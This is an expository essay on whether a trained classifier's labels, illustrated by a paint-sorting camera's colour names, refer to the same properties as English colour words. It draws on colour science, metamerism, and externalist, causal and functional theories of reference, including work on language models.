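# Do machine category labels refer to the same things as the human words they match?

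## What it means for a label and a word to refer to the same thing

A category label is the name a trained system outputs when it classifies something, such as "red", "cat" or "benign". People usually train such systems on examples that other people have named, so the labels are ordinary words and users read them that way. Whether a label refers to the same thing as the word it matches is a question in the philosophy of language and mind. Colour suits the question well because scientists can measure both the light that reaches an eye or a camera and which lights a person or a device tells apart.

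A paint warehouse might have a sorting machine that photographs each paint chip and prints a colour name. Its makers trained it on several thousand chips that English speakers had named, and in daylight it gives those chips the same names as the speakers did. Its camera has three kinds of sensor, as the human eye has three kinds of cone (the receptor cells used for daytime colour vision), but the sensors weight the wavelengths of light differently from the cones. When the machine prints "red", does the label refer to the property that English speakers call "red"?

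### Reference, extension and discrimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes reference as a relation between representational tokens, such as uses of a name, and objects or properties. For example, "Barack Obama" refers to a man. "Red" refers to a property that tomatoes, strawberries and cherries appear to have, according to Byrne and Hilbert's *Color realism and color science* (2003).

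The extension of a word or label is the set of things it correctly applies to, which can differ from the set of things it is actually applied to. Suppose the sorter prints "red" for an orange chip under a failing lamp. If its label refers to what English speakers call "red", the chip is outside the extension and the printout is a mistake. If the label refers to a slightly different property that the chip does have under that lamp, the printout is correct. The machine's complete output log would be the same in both cases, so the log alone is not enough to determine what the label refers to.

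Even if a label and a word applied to exactly the same things, they might refer to different properties. Two properties are coextensive when they belong to exactly the same things within some range of cases. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals but still refer to different properties. On the training chips in daylight, whatever the sorter responds to is coextensive with what people call "red". The match might not hold for other chips or under other lamps, and even if it did, the label and the word could refer to different properties.

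All this assumes that "red" refers to something. Byrne and Hilbert hold that colours are physical properties of surfaces, but they concede that the most popular opinion among colour scientists may be that no physical object is coloured. If that opinion is correct, neither people nor sorters ever apply "red" correctly to a chip, and we could ask only whether the word and the label attribute the same property to it.

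Internal discrimination is separate from all of these. It is which inputs a system or person treats as different, and how different. The sorter can print only a few names, but it has three sensor readings for each chip before it prints one, and two chips labeled "red" may have quite different readings. People likewise call both a brick and a cherry "red" but can easily tell them apart.

A person and the sorter can therefore agree on the name of every chip on a table even though each can tell apart some chips that the other cannot. Two sorters can also tell apart exactly the same chips but print different names for many of them. This would happen if they had identical cameras and identical processing up to the last step, but one was trained on names from English speakers and the other on names from speakers of a language with a single word for everything English speakers call "red" or "orange".

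### From a surface to three numbers

The sorter and its users may classify the same chip differently when the lighting changes. An object's surface reflectance is the proportion of incoming light that it reflects at each wavelength, and the illuminant is the light that falls on it. The light that reaches the eye or the camera is the product of the two at each wavelength, so a chip reflects a different mixture of light at noon than under a lamp. People compensate for much of this difference. Byrne and Hilbert point out that tomatoes do not seem to change colour when moved from a sunny vegetable patch to a kitchen with incandescent bulbs. This rough constancy is one reason they connect colour words with surfaces rather than with the light coming off them. A sorter trained only in daylight may lack this constancy.

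The eye or camera then reduces the mixture to three numbers. Finlayson and Zhu (2020), in *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric*, write the response of a camera's sensor *k* as

ρₖ = ∫ E(λ) S(λ) Qₖ(λ) dλ

where E is the illuminant, S the surface reflectance, Qₖ the sensitivity of that sensor and λ the wavelength. In words: at each wavelength, multiply the light by the reflectance and by the sensitivity, then add up the results. An equation of the same form gives the human response, with other curves in place of Qₖ. Those curves, the colour matching functions, come from experiments in which an observer adjusts three coloured lights until their mixture looks the same as a test light.

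A spectrum can vary in indefinitely many ways, so three numbers cannot fully record it. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a given observer or sensor cannot tell apart because they produce the same three numbers. Which stimuli are metamers depends on the sensitivities of the observer or sensor. *What Color is the Sky?* (Weiss and Springer, 2026) shows this with skylight, which contains energy at every wavelength but, for human cones, matches white light mixed with a single pure wavelength of about 479 nanometres, which is blue. This is why English speakers can use "blue" for both the sky and a band of the rainbow, although the two lights are physically very different. Weiss and Springer also simulated visual systems with three randomly placed sensors. For three of these systems, the pure wavelength that matched skylight was roughly 400, 540 and 580 nanometres, which people would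 call violet, green and yellow. These simulations show how large the effect can be, but commercial cameras are much closer to the human eye, so the effect in a warehouse should be smaller.

### One pair that matches for people, one that matches for the camera

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the mismatch in both directions. Divide the visible spectrum into four bands, from short wavelengths to long, and let the illuminant have equal energy in each. The three human cone types (S, M and L, for short, medium and long wavelengths) weigh the four bands as follows:

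- S: 3, 1, 0, 0
- M: 0, 3, 2, 0
- L: 0, 2, 3, 1

The camera's blue, green and red sensors use other weights:

- B: 2, 1, 0, 0
- G: 0, 3, 1, 0
- R: 0, 0, 2, 3

Now take three reddish chips.

| Chip | Reflectance in the four bands (%) | Human response (S, M, L) | Camera response (B, G, R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 30, 50, 70 | 60, 190, 280 | 50, 140, 310 |
| Q | 8, 36, 41, 85 | 60, 190, 280 | 52, 149, 337 |
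| T | 12, 26, 62, 62 | 62, 202, 300 | 50, 140, 310 |

Chips P and Q are metamers for people. Q reflects less than P in two bands and more in the other two, and these differences cancel out for each cone type. They do not cancel out for the camera, which gives different readings for the two chips. The camera gives identical readings for P and T, but human responses to them differ.

*Ambiguity, Invisibility, and Negativity* (Wilczek, 2023) gives a general method for finding different light spectra that a given set of sensors cannot tell apart. The method starts with a change to the spectrum that leaves every sensor's total the same. Such a change must be negative at some wavelengths, so it could not exist as a light by itself. But adding it to a real spectrum produces a second real spectrum that the sensors cannot distinguish from the first, provided that no value falls below zero. A different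 set of sensors will generally have a different set of changes it cannot detect.

A match also holds only under a given illuminant. Under a lamp with half the energy in the longest band, the response of the L cones drops to 245 for P and 237.5 for Q. People can then tell the chips apart if the difference is large enough.

If the sorter prints "red" whenever the R reading is more than twice the G reading, it prints "red" for all three chips. Suppose people also call all three "red". The sorter and the people then agree on every label, even though each can tell apart some chips that the other can't.

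The disagreement can also show up in the labels. If training had put the sorter's boundary at a ratio of 2.25 instead of 2, it would print "red" for Q and something else, perhaps "orange", for P, even though the two chips would look the same to people in that light. If English speakers put their own boundary between P and T, the sorter would disagree with them about one of the two, because it has the same three numbers for both. More training couldn't fix this as long as the program uses only those numbers.

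A camera has exactly the same metamers as the standard human observer only if its sensitivities are a linear transformation of the human colour matching functions, a requirement called the Luther condition. Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026) note in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction* that real sensors generally do not meet it. Finlayson and Zhu calculated the resulting error for one camera, a Canon 5D Mark II, on 1,995 measured reflectances in standard daylight. They applied the best single linear correction to the camera's readings and measured how far the results were from the human values, using a unit that is roughly the smallest difference a person can notice. The median error was 1.03, the 95th percentile 4.94 and the maximum 19.29. Under a yellowish standard light, the maximum rose to 26.41.

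So such a camera comes within about a just-noticeable difference of human vision for most surfaces, but is badly off for a few. This makes it realistic that the sorter could match people on thousands of ordinary chips and differ from them only on unusual ones. Metameric pairs seem to be uncommon among natural objects, according to Byrne and Hilbert, but modern dyes, inks and paints produce many near matches between physically different surfaces, so the sorter is more likely to encounter them in a paint warehouse than in an orchard.

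"People" here means the standard observer, a kind of average. Individuals with normal colour vision differ somewhat from this average and from one another. As a result, according to *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics* (2026), stimuli that match for the standard observer do not match for individual observers.

### Chips, colour terms and languages

Comparing a label with a word requires a common set of things to name, and for colour most researchers use Munsell chips. The Munsell system, devised by the American painter Albert Munsell in the early twentieth century, orders painted samples by hue, value (lightness) and chroma (strength of colour), in steps meant to look equal. A chip with the code 5R 4/14 has a hue in the middle of the red range, a value of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a high chroma of 14. Because the codes are standard, a laboratory and a field linguist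 in different countries can show their participants the same colours.

Researchers also need to decide which words to count, since English has thousands of names for colours. They usually count only basic colour terms, a category that the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay introduced in *Basic Color Terms* (1969). A basic colour term is a common single word, so "light blue" does not qualify. It does not name a kind of another colour, as "scarlet" names a kind of red, and it is not used for only a few sorts of object, as "blond" is. English is usually said to have eleven: black, white, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink, orange and grey.

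A focal colour is a best example of one of these categories. Speakers who disagree about where red becomes orange mostly choose the same few chips as the best red. A machine that sorts focal chips the way people do has therefore passed an easy test. People disagree about the chips near a boundary, so there is no clear standard for judging the machine wrong on those.

Languages also draw the boundaries between colours in different places. The World Color Survey collected names for 330 colour chips from native speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) analysed these names, along with American English data, in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*. The languages vary in how many categories they have and where those categories lie, but not arbitrarily. The researchers found that all of the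 languages come close to a theoretical optimum in balancing the complexity of the vocabulary against how accurately a listener can recover the colour a speaker had in mind. They also found that a single number, the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity, accounts for much of the difference between languages.

Languages divide colours differently, so no colour has a single human word. Other languages have words that cover more than the English word "red", less than it, or a range that partly overlaps with it. The sorter's makers used names from English speakers, so the English word is the one to compare with its label.

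### The question and four answers

Suppose a trained system's label agrees with a word of a particular language in every case within some range, but the distinctions the system makes internally differ from those the language's speakers make. Does the label refer to the same property as the word, and what fact about the system, its surroundings or its users makes this so?

Philosophers and AI researchers have offered materials for four answers:

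- **Usage:** The label refers to whatever the speakers' shared practice with the word picks out, because that practice sets the standard by which people train and correct the system.
- **Response to the world:** The label refers to the property in the world to which it responds, and so it shares the word's reference only if people's use of the word responds to that same property.
- **Internal structure:** The label means what the word means to the extent that it has the same place in the system's similarity structure, the full set of distances between items as the system represents them, as the word has in the speakers' own.
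- **Reference through people:** The label refers to nothing by itself, and is about red only because the people who build the machine and read its output use it to talk about red.

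## The view that human usage fixes what a label refers to

On the usage view, the paint sorter's "red" refers to the same thing as English speakers' "red", because its makers took the word from those speakers and trained the machine to follow their usage. How well the sorter finds red chips affects how often its label is right, but not what the label refers to. The main support for this view is semantic externalism, the position that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine what her words refer to. The philosophers Hilary Putnam, Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge developed it in the 1970s with examples about people, and others have since applied it to machines.

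Putnam and Kripke argued against descriptivism, the view that competent speakers associate a name with a description and that the name refers to whatever the description fits best. On this view, a speaker must know something that singles out what she is talking about.

### Referring to what one cannot tell apart

Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) contains two well-known examples. One concerns elms and beeches, which many English speakers cannot tell apart. As Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

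1. A speaker has no beliefs that distinguish elms from beeches, and she could not sort the trees if someone asked her to.
2. If she points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false.
3. What she says is false only if her word "beech" refers to beeches and not to elms.
4. So her word refers to beeches alone, although nothing she believes or can do separates them from elms.

If someone rejects the second premise and holds that "beech" covers both trees when she uses it, they must also say that a botanist would be wrong to correct her and that she would have no reason to accept the correction. Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for.

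His other example is Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where everything looks and behaves as it does here, except that the liquid in the rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. The argument compares one speaker from each planet, at a time before anyone knew chemistry. It assumes that the two have the same beliefs about the liquid they call "water" and recognise it in the same way, but that the Earth speaker's word refers to H2O and the other's to XYZ, which is why we can truly say that there is no water on Twin Earth. If beliefs and powers of recognition fixed reference, the two words would refer to the same liquid. Since they don't, something else must make the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen say it is the history of each word, because people on Earth used "water" around H2O and people on Twin Earth used it around XYZ.

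Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) makes a similar case about names. Suppose a man knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist. That description also fits Murray Gell-Mann and many others, yet the man can still use the name to talk about Feynman, so the description can't be what connects him to Feynman. Kripke proposed that a chain of communication connects them instead. Someone introduces a name, for example by giving it to a baby, and people pick it up from one another until it reaches a speaker who has never met the person named. He added that everyone who picks up the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition.

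A speaker's description can fit the wrong person. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence falsely credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel did. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel. But when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel.

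Burge's *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) describes a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history and experiences, in a community that uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh as well. There the man's complaint could be true. Since the man himself is the same in both cases, usage in the community as a whole must explain the difference in what he says and thinks.

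These arguments all imply that a speaker can refer to something she can't distinguish from other things. She can do this by using a word to refer to what others already refer to with it, which philosophers call reference borrowing. For example, a customer who can't tell vermilion from scarlet can still order vermilion paint by telephone, and if the shop sends scarlet, it has sent the wrong paint.

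Some of these arguments apply to "red" better than others. On Twin Earth, a visitor from Earth would stop calling the liquid "water" once a chemist had analysed it. People don't seem to treat colours this way. Chips P and Q in the earlier calculation reflect light differently but look the same, and someone who learned of the difference would probably go on calling both red. There are also no experts on red in the way there are experts on elms. Burge's argument needs neither a hidden chemical nature nor experts, and he listed colour adjectives among the words it covers. If he is right, someone who applies "red" too widely makes a mistake by her community's standard, as the man with the painful thigh did.

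### From training text to a language model's words

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this reasoning to language models. They ask whether a model's sentence containing the name "Peano" is more like a text message from Luke or like a trail of ants in the sand that happens to spell the same words. Luke's message is a false statement about Peano, but the trail isn't about him at all. A sceptic would put the model with the ants, because the model has only received strings of symbols, and a string's shape does not determine what it refers to.

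Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote those strings and used them to refer. If a model trained on the sentence Luke read then outputs "Peano", the model's use of the name has the same sort of history as Luke's. Luke has never met Peano either and knows nothing true and substantive about him, so the model's lack of contact with the world can't by itself rule out reference. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy gradually learned to exchange messages competently, most people would presumably accept that he could use "Peano" to refer to Peano.

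They do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think the central question is whether a model's use of a word traces back to the referent in the right way, which depends largely on whether the model belongs to a speech community. They find some initial evidence that current models do belong to one, since the models interact in apparently ordinary ways. They also consider the objection that a member of the community must draw some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". This is no special difficulty for a language model, because it learns relations between words. They leave open whether a model has even the minimal intention to use words as its community does.

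Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that many expressions in models' output refer, and that they refer to the same things as when people use them. He divides Kripke's account of reference into two parts: how a reference is fixed and how it is passed on. In his view, people have already fixed the reference of "Barack Obama", so a model only needs to join the chain of people who pass it on. The people who wrote the training text were links in chains that go back to Obama, and Koch proposes that training preserves the reference as it passes from their text to the model's output.

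Kripke requires each new user of a word to intend to keep its reference, which is a problem for Koch because he assumes that models have no mental states. Koch points out that the requirement can be read in several ways. On a demanding reading, a speaker must intend to refer to the same thing as the people she learned the word from, while on a weaker one it is enough that she does not intend to use the word differently. The man with the aardvark fails even the weaker test, but a model without intentions passes it. Koch concludes that reference does not require any intention that would exclude language models.

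Others reject this Kripkean strategy. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls it needlessly controversial and proposes an alternative inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch (2025) raises objections to that alternative in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but allows that the model's outputs can have meaning through its designers' intentions.

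### From human labels to a classifier's output

Unlike a language model, the paint sorter holds no conversations and draws no inferences, so Mandelkern and Linzen's evidence that models belong to a speech community doesn't apply to it. It also doesn't produce words by continuing text that people wrote. A typical classifier of this kind has one output unit for each category, say eleven for the basic colour terms of English. It calculates a score for each unit, finds the highest, and looks up that unit's number in a list. If the number is 3 and the engineers listed "red" third, the machine prints "red".

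The printed word and the number could each refer to red. It is easy to argue that the printed word does, because the engineers typed it into the list as an English word, so its history runs back through them to other English speakers. But that history doesn't depend on how the sorter works. It would be the same if nobody had trained the network and it printed colour names at random, or if the engineers had replaced the network with a die that had a colour name on each face. Rolling the die next to a chip wouldn't classify the chip, even though the word on the die may well refer to red.

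The number has no such history, because nobody used 3 to stand for red before the engineers made the list. If it refers to red at all, the engineers' decision and the training must have made it do so. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, offer an account of how training could do this. Their example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, whose assessment leads a bank to deny a mortgage to a customer named Lucie. They ask what makes the program's output refer to being high risk.

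They argue that examining a network's weights is the wrong way to find out what its labels refer to. Studying a banknote's molecules wouldn't show why it is valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. They think the content of a network's output similarly depends on the network's surroundings and history. They therefore disagree with those who infer from a network's obscure inner workings that it must represent strange properties that people can't express.

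But Cappelen and Dever do not think Kripke's account applies to machines as it stands, because SmartCredit never points at anything or gives it a name, and has no intention to use a word as others do. They propose to keep the account's general pattern and drop the details peculiar to humans. The programmers label past cases "high risk" or "low risk", compare the network's outputs with these labels, and adjust the weights to improve the match. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, enough rounds of this training anchor the output to the property of being high risk, so that the output is about that property.

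On this proposal, training gives the sorter's number 3 a connection to red that it would lack in an untrained network. The proposal also fits what engineers would do if someone accidentally swapped "red" and "green" in the list after training. The sorter would print "green" for red chips, and the printed word would be false. The engineers would correct the list and leave the network alone, because it would still be assigning 3 to red chips, as they had trained it to do.

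The account becomes less clear when the training labels contain errors. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who mistakenly marks three people, A, B and C, as high risk among thousands of other cases. They consider two rules for what the output then refers to. It could refer to the property that all the cases with that label actually share, which might be "being high risk or being one of A, B and C", or to the property that Pat intended to mark, which is being high risk.

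For colour, the rule about shared properties can leave a label's reference unsettled even if every label is correct. All the training chips labelled "red" are red, but they may also all produce an R reading more than twice the G reading. The rule then fits both properties equally well, although some other chips have only one of them. Under the rule about intentions, the label refers to red things, because the people who named the chips meant to say which were red and knew nothing of the camera's readings. The usage view therefore seems to need the rule about intentions, or something close to it.

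What a label refers to can also depend on how engineers penalise errors in training. A classifier usually gives each category a probability, and Cappelen and Dever compare two ways of scoring it when the probability given to the correct category falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The Brier score, which squares the errors, rises from 1.9602 to about 1.9960, or less than 2 per cent. The log-loss score, which uses the logarithm of the probability, rises from 2 to 3, or 50 per cent, so training with log-loss discourages confident mistakes more strongly. In their example, SmartCredit often makes such mistakes about people who speculate in bitcoin. They suggest that the output might then be about high risk under the Brier score, but about "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" under log-loss.

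To decide between such interpretations, they recommend choosing the account of reference that gives users the most knowledge, a principle they adapt from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In the warehouse, this principle would probably favour ordinary red over a property defined by camera readings, since the staff want to know which chips their customers would call red. Surprisingly, moving an unaltered machine to a different workplace could change what its label refers to, because what gives users the most knowledge depends partly on which cases they meet and what they do with the answers.

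### Whether training on labels is borrowing

Training on human labels resembles reference borrowing in that people already use "red" to refer to red, and training repeatedly corrects the network where it departs from their usage. If borrowing only requires acquiring a word from people who already use it, through a process that holds the learner to their usage, the sorter qualifies. Kripke's original condition also requires the learner to intend to use the word with the same reference as those people. The sorter meets that condition only if the intentions of the engineers and the people who named the chips can stand in for its own.

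Koch describes a weaker reading of Kripke, which requires only that a borrower have no conflicting intentions. The sorter would count as borrowing reference on this reading, but so would the die. The sorter differs from the die because it was trained, so any account of borrowing for classifiers has to include the process of correction.

The machine case also differs from the human one. The speaker who can't recognise an elm makes up for it by deferring to others, and if someone tells her that the tree is an elm, she takes back what she said. The sorter can recognise most red chips, but once in use it keeps printing the same wrong answer until its makers accept the correction and retrain it. Cappelen and Dever raise harder cases, in which engineers copy or alter a trained network. In one, they take a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and adjust its weights using a description of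 another kind of duck, the eider, without training it on new photographs. The new network may label eiders reliably, but it isn't obvious that it has inherited a reference to them from anyone.

If training does count as borrowing, then on the usage view the sorter's label still refers to red even where its readings don match human vision. For example, the sorter gives identical readings for chips P and T, which people can tell apart. If English speakers call only one of them red, the sorter is wrong about one of the chips, like the speaker who points at an elm and says "beech".

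The view also implies that the outputs of two physically identical sorters can differ in reference. Suppose someone trained a second sorter on names that a random number generator had assigned to the chips, and by coincidence they matched the names English speakers had given. The two networks could end up with the same weights, but only the first would have learned from people who were referring to red, so only its output number could have inherited that reference. Externalists can accept this result, since a perfect counterfeit banknote also differs from a real one only in its origin.

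### Whether history picks out one property

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen in *Computational Linguistics*, Ostertag (2025) argues that they conclude too quickly that language models' words can refer. He criticizes a view he calls naive externalism, which holds that a word's history is enough to ground its reference. He notes that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their optimism depends on it.

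His argument relies on a theory of explanation. When we ask why something happened, we usually mean why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer has to cite a difference between what happened and the alternative. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Untreated syphilis still explains why John has paresis and two other people do not, if John is the only one of the three who had untreated syphilis.

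The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since H2O was present in that history on Earth and XYZ was not, but it does not explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Oxygen was present whenever H2O was, so every causal chain that leads back to one also leads back to the other.

Ostertag considers several repairs to this view. Adding that speakers defer to chemists isn't enough, because chemists who use "water" around H2O also use it around oxygen. A defender could reply that chemists, in scientific communication, use the word only around pure samples of H2O. The defender would then have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to exactly those uses, and the explanation couldn't appeal to the speakers' beliefs or abilities. Ostertag also cites evidence that chemists vary in what they accept as water. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept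 the ordinary mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment may not.

The problem is at least as serious for "red". Every red thing people have used to teach the word was also coloured, so a history of encounters with red things is also a history of encounters with coloured things. Appealing to experts is less promising here than it was for "water". Ostertag remarks that a whole community can't sensibly defer to itself, and with "red" there is hardly anyone else to defer to.

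A defender of the usage view can reply that this is a problem about how "red" came to refer to red in the first place. English speakers had solved it somehow before anyone built the sorter, so the sorter's label only needs to inherit the word's reference. But the inheritance needs explaining too, because a label can come from a word without keeping its reference. In Kripke's example of a pet aardvark named "Napoleon", the name's history leads back to the emperor, but the name refers to the aardvark.

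Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other people's usage. He doubts that either condition holds. For the sorter, the engineers and the people who named the chips can supply the missing intentions. This makes the label's reference more secure, but it brings the usage view closer to the view that labels refer only through people.

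### Adjectives, speakers and profiles

Baggio and Murphy object to this view in *On the referential capacity of language models*. As internalists, they explain meaning mainly by what goes on in the minds of speakers and hearers. They point out that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only proper names and words for natural kinds. Other words, such as "democracy" and "love", also have histories, but it is hard to say what thing in the world those histories lead back to.

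Baggio and Murphy think many adjectives don't fit an externalist account, so their argument may apply to "red". They imagine John and James hunting each other. John chases James athletically but not skilfully, while James chases John skilfully but not athletically. If there is only one event, it can't have all these features, so they conclude that the descriptions reflect how people think more than how the world is. An externalist could answer that there are two chases. The example also has little bearing on paint chips, which people don't describe in contradictory ways. The everyday use of "red" is a bigger problem, because red hair and red wine are not the colour of a red chip. The sorter avoids this problem only because it handles nothing but chips.

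Koch extends his argument beyond names to what he calls paradigm terms, which are roughly words for whatever is relevantly like certain standard samples. "Red" may be such a term, since speakers largely agree on the best examples of red.

Baggio and Murphy's more basic objection is that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks, and they think the difference lies in what the reader takes to be behind them. If so, neither the sorter's label nor the word "red" in a dictionary refers to anything by itself. Yet they still want to call a machine's statements true or false, so they suggest that a model's output can be about the same subject as a person's words would be, even though the model cannot refer to it. This concession largely supports the usage view, because if the sorter's "red" is about red, then printing it for a green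 chip is an error by the standard of the English word.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that models can inherit a connection to the world from human language, but argues that externalists don't fully describe reference. A chain of uses may connect "Paris" with the city, though it doesn't explain how a model treats the word differently in a sentence about the Louvre and in one about Paris, Texas. Rhee proposes that a word refers through a referential profile, an organised set of abilities to distinguish its referent from other things, draw inferences about it, accept corrections and continue a conversation appropriately. People build such profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model could have at most a derivative version, which training extracts from the traces people's profiles leave in text.

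The sorter would have a very thin profile. It can distinguish red chips from others, but it can't infer that a red chip is coloured or explain why it called a chip red. Whether this affects what its label refers to depends on whose profile counts. Luke's profile for Peano consists of little more than one false sentence. If each user of a word needed a rich profile of their own, Luke couldn't refer to Peano, and the speaker who can't tell elms from beeches would have trouble referring to elms. If the profile can belong to the community, the sorter could borrow the reference of "red" despite its own thin profile.

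## The view that a label refers to what it responds to in the world

On the usage view, the sorter's label gets its reference from the people who named the training chips. Other views start from what causes the machine to print the label. Smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes it, whether or not anyone has agreed to treat it as one. Perhaps the sorter's "red" similarly refers to red because red chips make the machine print it.

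Philosophers developed these views mainly to explain what thoughts are about. Shea (2018) says in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that the word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think about cats. This can't also explain what the thoughts are about, because each thought would need another thought to interpret it, without end. Some mental states must therefore be about things without anyone interpreting them. If causes or history can explain this in a brain, they might also explain it in a machine.

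The sorter can print "red" for a chip that isn't red. Suppose chip O reflects 10, 30, 60 and 50 per cent of the light in the four bands of the earlier calculation, and people call it orange. In light with equal energy in all four bands, the camera's green reading is 150 and its red reading is 270. The ratio of red to green is 1.8, which is below the sorter's boundary of 2, so it prints "orange". If a failing lamp gives off 50 per cent more energy in the longest band, the red reading rises to 345 and the ratio to 2.3, so the sorter prints "red".

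If the label refers to whatever causes the sorter to print it, it refers to something like "red, or orange under this lamp", and the printout is correct. Any further cause would also be included in what the label refers to, so the sorter could never be wrong. Philosophers usually call this problem of error the disjunction problem, because of the "or". In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober give the example of a belief caused by dogs and also by foxes seen at a distance. If a theory implies that the belief is about dogs or distant foxes, then on that theory the belief is never false. They allow that a few kinds of belief may never be false, but they reject any theory on which no belief can be false.

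Causes that involve no error raise the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, asking someone what kind of animal Fido is can make her think of a dog, although she hasn't mistaken the question for a dog. An engineer might likewise press a test button that makes the sorter print "red". The sorter hasn't misclassified a chip, but a theory still has to explain why "red" doesn't refer to presses of the button.

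The other difficulty is that a label has a chain of causes. A red chip affects the light, the light affects the sensors, and the sensor readings lead to the printout. A theory must explain why the label refers to the chip's colour, if it does, and not to the light or the sensor readings.

### Information carried during training

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske defined information in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that a chip is red only if, given the signal, the probability that the chip is red is 1. This definition alone leaves no room for error, because a single orange chip labeled "red" would show that the label didn't carry that information. Dretske therefore tied content to a learning period, in which a teacher corrects the learner until she uses "red" only for red things. The information the word carries by the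 end of this period fixes its content, so she can use it wrongly afterwards. On this account, the sorter's "red" refers to red if, during training, it came to carry the information that a chip was red. If so, the printout for chip O is an error, because it came after training.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. This objection has little force against the sorter, because its engineers stop training at a definite moment and don't change the weights afterwards. His other objection is harder to answer. Even during training, the sorter would have printed "red" for chip O if someone had shown it the chip under the failing lamp. So the label already responded to orange chips under such a lamp as well as to red ones, and it carried the information that a chip was red only because nobody used such a lamp during training. If the reply is that the engineers would have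 corrected the mistake, then their standards, rather than the information the label carried, settle what it refers to.

Accepting a probability below 1 doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that in one week the sorter prints "red" for all 200 of the red chips it examines, for 20 of the 50 orange chips under the lamp, and for nothing else. When it prints "red", the probability that the chip is red is 200 out of 220, or about 0.91. The probability that the chip is either red or orange under the lamp is 1. If a label refers to the most probable condition given that label, then "red" will never refer to red rather than to the disjunction, because adding an alternative can't make a statement less probable.

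Going in the opposite direction, from color to label, gives a better result. If a chip is red, the probability that the sorter prints "red" is 1, whereas if it is either red or orange under the lamp, the probability is 220 out of 250, or 0.88. But this difference depends on how we describe the alternative. If the only orange chips we include are the 20 that set off the label, the probability is 1 for both candidates.

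### Errors that depend on correct uses

Fodor's own answer was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he first published it in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990. Someone who mistakes a distant fox for a dog would not think "dog" if dogs didn't usually make her think it. But dogs would still make her think it if foxes never fooled her. On this account, the sorter's "red" refers to red if red chips cause the label, other things cause it only because red chips do, and red chips would still cause it if nothing else did.

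Chip O seems to fit this pattern. If the engineers replaced the lamp, the sorter would stop printing "red" for O but would still print it for red chips. If they retrained the network to print something else for red chips, it would presumably stop printing "red" for O as well.

Raising the boundary gives the opposite result. In daylight, the red chips P, Q and T have ratios between 2.21 and 2.27, while O has a ratio of 2.3 under the lamp. If the engineers raised the boundary from 2 to 2.28, the sorter would stop printing "red" for those three chips but would still print it for O. Fodor meant the dependence to hold between general laws, not individual chips, so he could dismiss this as a special case. He would still need a reason why changing the lamp, rather than the boundary, is the right way to break a connection. The obvious reason is that the sorter is supposed to detect red chips, which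 appeals to the sorter's purpose.

### The function of a label

Functional theories explain what a thing is for by its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A heart that has stopped still has this function, even though it fails to perform it. In the same way, a state with the function of responding to red can occur by mistake when nothing red is there. Dretske later adopted a functional theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988).

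In "Biosemantics" (1989), the philosopher Ruth Millikan focuses more on how a system uses a representation than on what causes it. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, including a pellet. But snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food, so on her approach the signal behind the snap is about food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. The sorter's label would refer to red if its users have succeeded in the past because the chips were red. When a customer orders red paint, the warehouse staff rely on the printout, and the order goes well only if the paint is red. If they rely on the printout for chip O, the customer gets orange paint, so the printout was wrong. Orange chips under the lamp can prompt the label, but they don't help explain why people kept using it.

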